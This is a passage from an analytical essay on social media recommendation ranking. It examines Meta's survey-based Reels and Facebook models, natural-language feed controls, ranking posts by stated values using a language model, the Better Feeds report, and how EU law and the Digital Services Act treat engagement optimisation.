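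Displaying the numbers would probably be more of a cause than the ranking. A platform could show like counts beside posts in chronological order, or rank by predicted likes and show no counts. Researchers could separate the two by randomly hiding the counts for some users, without changing the ranking, and asking both groups some months later to choose between described outcomes such as the conversation and the 500 likes. They would need to exclude people who earn money from their posts, because a comedian who sells tickets through her account, for example, has good reason to watch her follower count, whatever she values.

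Nguyen relies on others' empirical work to show that value capture happens. He uses the Twitter case only as an illustration, and his best evidence concerns law school applicants, many of whom came to want the highest-ranked school instead of working out what they wanted from a legal education. His main argument explains why capture is bad even for people who choose it. Institutions need numbers that are stable and easy to compare, so their metrics leave out whatever is subtle or particular to one person. Someone who adopts such a metric stops adjusting her values to her own life. In return she gets clear goals and constant feedback, and Nguyen accepts that the exchange may sometimes be worthwhile.

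### Why some proxy is unavoidable

One defence of the platforms is that any service with a billion users has to measure something, because it can't ask every user what they want before each page loads. A bus company counts passengers without asking why they are travelling, and passengers don't feel wronged by this.

This defence succeeds against the broadest version of the moral claim, that counting actions is disrespectful in itself. It is weaker against the narrower claim that it is disrespectful to count people's actions while ignoring the reasons they give for them. For example, passengers might tell a bus company that the 8 o'clock bus is full only because the 7.30 never comes, and the company might reply that a full bus proves they like the timetable. Ekstrand and Willemsen draw on the physicist Ursula Franklin's idea of reciprocity, the give and take of people who talk face to face.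 They argue that without it, users can only take or leave what a service gives them.

Nguyen's distinction suggests a workable test. A company uses engagement as a controlled proxy if it changes the metric when evidence shows that the metric serves people badly, even at some cost. By this standard, a platform could rank mainly by clicks without wronging anyone. The test also applies to the alternatives to engagement ranking, because each replaces clicks with another measurable quantity.

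### Asking people and predicting their answers

Meta interrupts randomly chosen viewing sessions on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, to ask, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how a small model learns from these answers to predict what people would say about other videos. Meta converts each answer to a yes or a no and weights the responses to correct for people who don't reply. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's predictions. Meta then modestly boosts videos that the model predicts will match a person's interests and moves down those it predicts won't.

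In its post, Meta described an offline test of how well it could predict people's survey answers about whether a video matched their interests. When the company's old rule of thumb predicted a match, the person agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this figure, called precision, to 63.2%. It also raised accuracy, the share of all predictions, yes or no, that were right, from 59.5% to 71.5%. The trade publication Social Media Today mixed the two measures when it reported that the surveys had raised the recommendations' alignment with people's true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%. Neither measure shows what share of the videos in the feed suited people.

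Meta also reports that recall, the share of true matches that were found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. The three measures together imply that people said yes to about 39% of the videos in the test. The table applies these figures to 1,000 videos.

| Out of 1,000 videos | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that matched people's interests | 393 | 393 |
| Videos predicted to match | 369 | 411 |
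| Correct predictions of a match | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Always guessing no would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rule, but would never have found a match. Evidently, either likes and watch time were a poor guide to what people said interested them, or Meta misinterpreted them.

When Meta used the survey in a live test with more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2%, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. The improvement in ratings is partly expected, since the model had learned to predict them. The new proxy is a predicted yes to a question about interests, which doesn't measure whether the time was well spent. The woman who lost half an hour to hydraulic press videos could truthfully say that the seventh one matched her interests very well.

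### How a company chooses its question

*Retentive Relevance* (2026), by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compares three survey questions, each with between 58,000 and 77,000 answers collected in 18 countries. The questions asked whether a video matched the person's interests, whether it had been worth their time, and how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like it.

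The researchers then tested which survey answers helped predict whether a person would return the next day. A model with no survey answers was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answers about coming back raised this to 83.0%. Adding the answers about interests (78.2%) or time well spent (78.0%) instead did not significantly improve accuracy. The answers about coming back also helped with predictions for people with little recorded history.

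The researchers wanted to know what people thought of a video, but they preferred the survey question whose answers best predicted retention. Asking people whether they will return unsurprisingly predicts whether they do. A person's view that a video had been a waste of time counted for less because it didn't affect whether she came back. By the test of controlled use, this is a worrying way to choose a survey question, since it excludes in advance the complaints that would conflict with engagement.

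The ranking system uses the new prediction cautiously. If the model gives at least a 76% probability that a viewer would say she is likely to return for more, the video's score gets a fixed bonus. Below 38%, the score falls in proportion to the shortfall, so a video at 20% loses more than one at 30%. Between 38% and 76%, the score stays the same.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of objectionable content fell by 1.36% and uses of the "not interested" button by 2.6%. (The paper calls its figures both percentages and percentage points, but a number of sessions can only change by a percentage.) Survey-based ranking therefore seems to have made the feed somewhat less annoying without reducing engagement. Bakhshi and colleagues say two weeks can't establish its effect on long-run value.

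Other companies and researchers also have too few survey answers. *USM* (2024) describes a system that uses in-feed surveys to limit bad experiences, because complaints are so rare that they tend to have little effect on ranking models. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) tries to combine abundant behavioural data with sparse questionnaire answers, which it treats as a direct reflection of people's true satisfaction. This overrates surveys, because many people don't answer them and a five-point scale records no more of a person's reasons than a like button does.

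### Telling the feed what to show

People could give their reasons if they could write to the system. Trattner describes controls for Facebook, announced by Meta on 13 October 2026, that accept interests and feedback in users' own words. A language model interprets what a person writes, and recommendations can change within the same session. Someone can ask for fewer disaster videos while keeping her local newspaper, which would be hard to express through clicks.

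Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so their effect depends on how much weight the instructions get. Suppose a flood video has a ranking score of 0.12 and a gardening video has 0.10. A woman asks to see fewer disaster videos, and the system subtracts 0.05 from the flood video's score, which moves it to second place. A week later, a flood hits near her mother's house, and she opens every report she sees. If her clicks raise the predicted engagement of flood videos by 0.05, they return to the top of her feed, although she never withdrew her request.

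Trattner argues that an explicit request to pause or remove a topic should last for a stated time unless the person changes it, while a softer "show less" request could still adapt to later behaviour. Platforms should also let people remove one inferred interest without losing the rest, and explain what will replace it. Existing tools often fall short. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but the system immediately starts learning from their behaviour again, and TikTok says its topic controls don't remove subjects entirely.

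The company decides how much engagement to give up when it sets the weight on a user's instruction. An instruction that always overrode predicted clicks could reduce engagement substantially, while one with hardly any weight would barely change engagement or the recommendations. The language model's interpretation of the instruction is also a new proxy for what the user wants. A request for "fewer disasters" might or might not cover a documentary about the *Titanic*.

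Few people use such controls. When Facebook introduced "show more" and "show less" buttons, people clicked them so rarely compared with likes that engineers had to train a model to predict people's preferences from limited data, according to Meta (2022). Written instructions may attract more people because they are easier than menus. Still, as Trattner says, controls can't replace safe defaults for those who never open the settings.

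### Ranking by stated values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues went further and removed predicted engagement from the final ordering. The language model GPT-4o scored each post on X from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's ranking score was the weighted sum of its value scores.

For example, a user might weight caring at 1, achievement at −0.5 and everything else at 0. A post that raises money for a sick neighbour might score 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, for a total of 4. A colleague's announcement of his promotion might score 1 for caring and 6 for achievement, for a total of −2, and rank at the bottom.

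In the first experiment, the researchers showed 141 people two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value that mattered to them, and asked which contained more of that value. People were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 89.7% of the time for caring, but did no better than chance for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting others.

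In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Recognition didn't drop much further as people moved more sliders. People's settings correlated moderately with the values they had reported in a questionnaire, averaging 0.39 among those who could adjust all 19 sliders.

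These experiments show that people can recognise a feed that reflects their chosen values, but not that they would prefer to use it. Each person used the system in a single session, so its effect on engagement is unknown. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving anti-democratic posts down the feed did not measurably reduce engagement, but that is a much smaller change than reordering everything. The posts had also already passed through X's engagement ranking, and a feed that drew on every available post might do better or worse.

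The new proxy is a language model's judgement of which values a post expresses, but a post can express a value without serving it. For example, a company's sentimental advertisement about caring for the elderly might score 6, while a dull notice of a day centre's opening hours scores 0. If platforms adopted this ranking, marketers would soon learn to write posts that scored well. People might also filter out all values except their own, and the researchers suggest limiting how far anyone can push a value above or below its usual level in the population.

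### Ideal preferences and longer tests

Khambatta and colleagues' 2023 experiment on ideal preferences gives clearer evidence of a loss to the business, since people were less likely to choose the recommendations that matched their ideals. A subscription service might recover the loss because people were more willing to pay, but an advertising business probably wouldn't if people also spent less time there. The proxy here is people's descriptions of their better selves, which may partly reflect what they think they ought to say.

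*Better Feeds* (2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, leaves the choice of proxy more open. It asks platforms to optimise for long-term user value, defined as outcomes that match people's considered, forward-looking preferences. It also asks them to publish the signals and weights they use and the metrics by which they judge their product teams. Finally, it recommends that platforms exempt some users from new ranking changes for a year or more, compare them with other users, and publish the results.

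Publishing how teams are judged addresses the claim about companies more directly than any change to the ranking formula. A team whose bonus depends on daily visits will tend to find reasons to promote whatever raises them, whatever the formula is called. The long tests would show whether a gain in clicks lasts and how it affects people's own assessments. How much engagement fell would depend on the results and whether the company acted on them. Someone would still have to decide how to measure long-term value, and little but the name would change if a company defined it as retention.

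### What the law asks of a ranking

European law regulates what platforms disclose about their rankings and what choices they offer users, but mostly lets platforms decide what to optimize for. Trattner explains that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommenders and how people can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. A platform could meet both requirements and still rank by predicted replies, as long as it disclosed this. The version without profiling could even list the posts with the most likes, which would count everyone's engagement instead of predicting one person's.

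The European Commission goes further for children. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that feedback from users have swift, direct and lasting effects, and that platforms give what children explicitly tell them priority over signals from their behaviour when ranking content. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms have met their duties to protect minors.

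In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaks the Act. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok would have to change the recommender as well as the other features. TikTok rejected the finding. The Commission objected to the compulsive use that a design can encourage, which is narrower than objecting to engagement as a goal. It is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address unfair personalisation and could set rules on how long a platform must honour a user's request.
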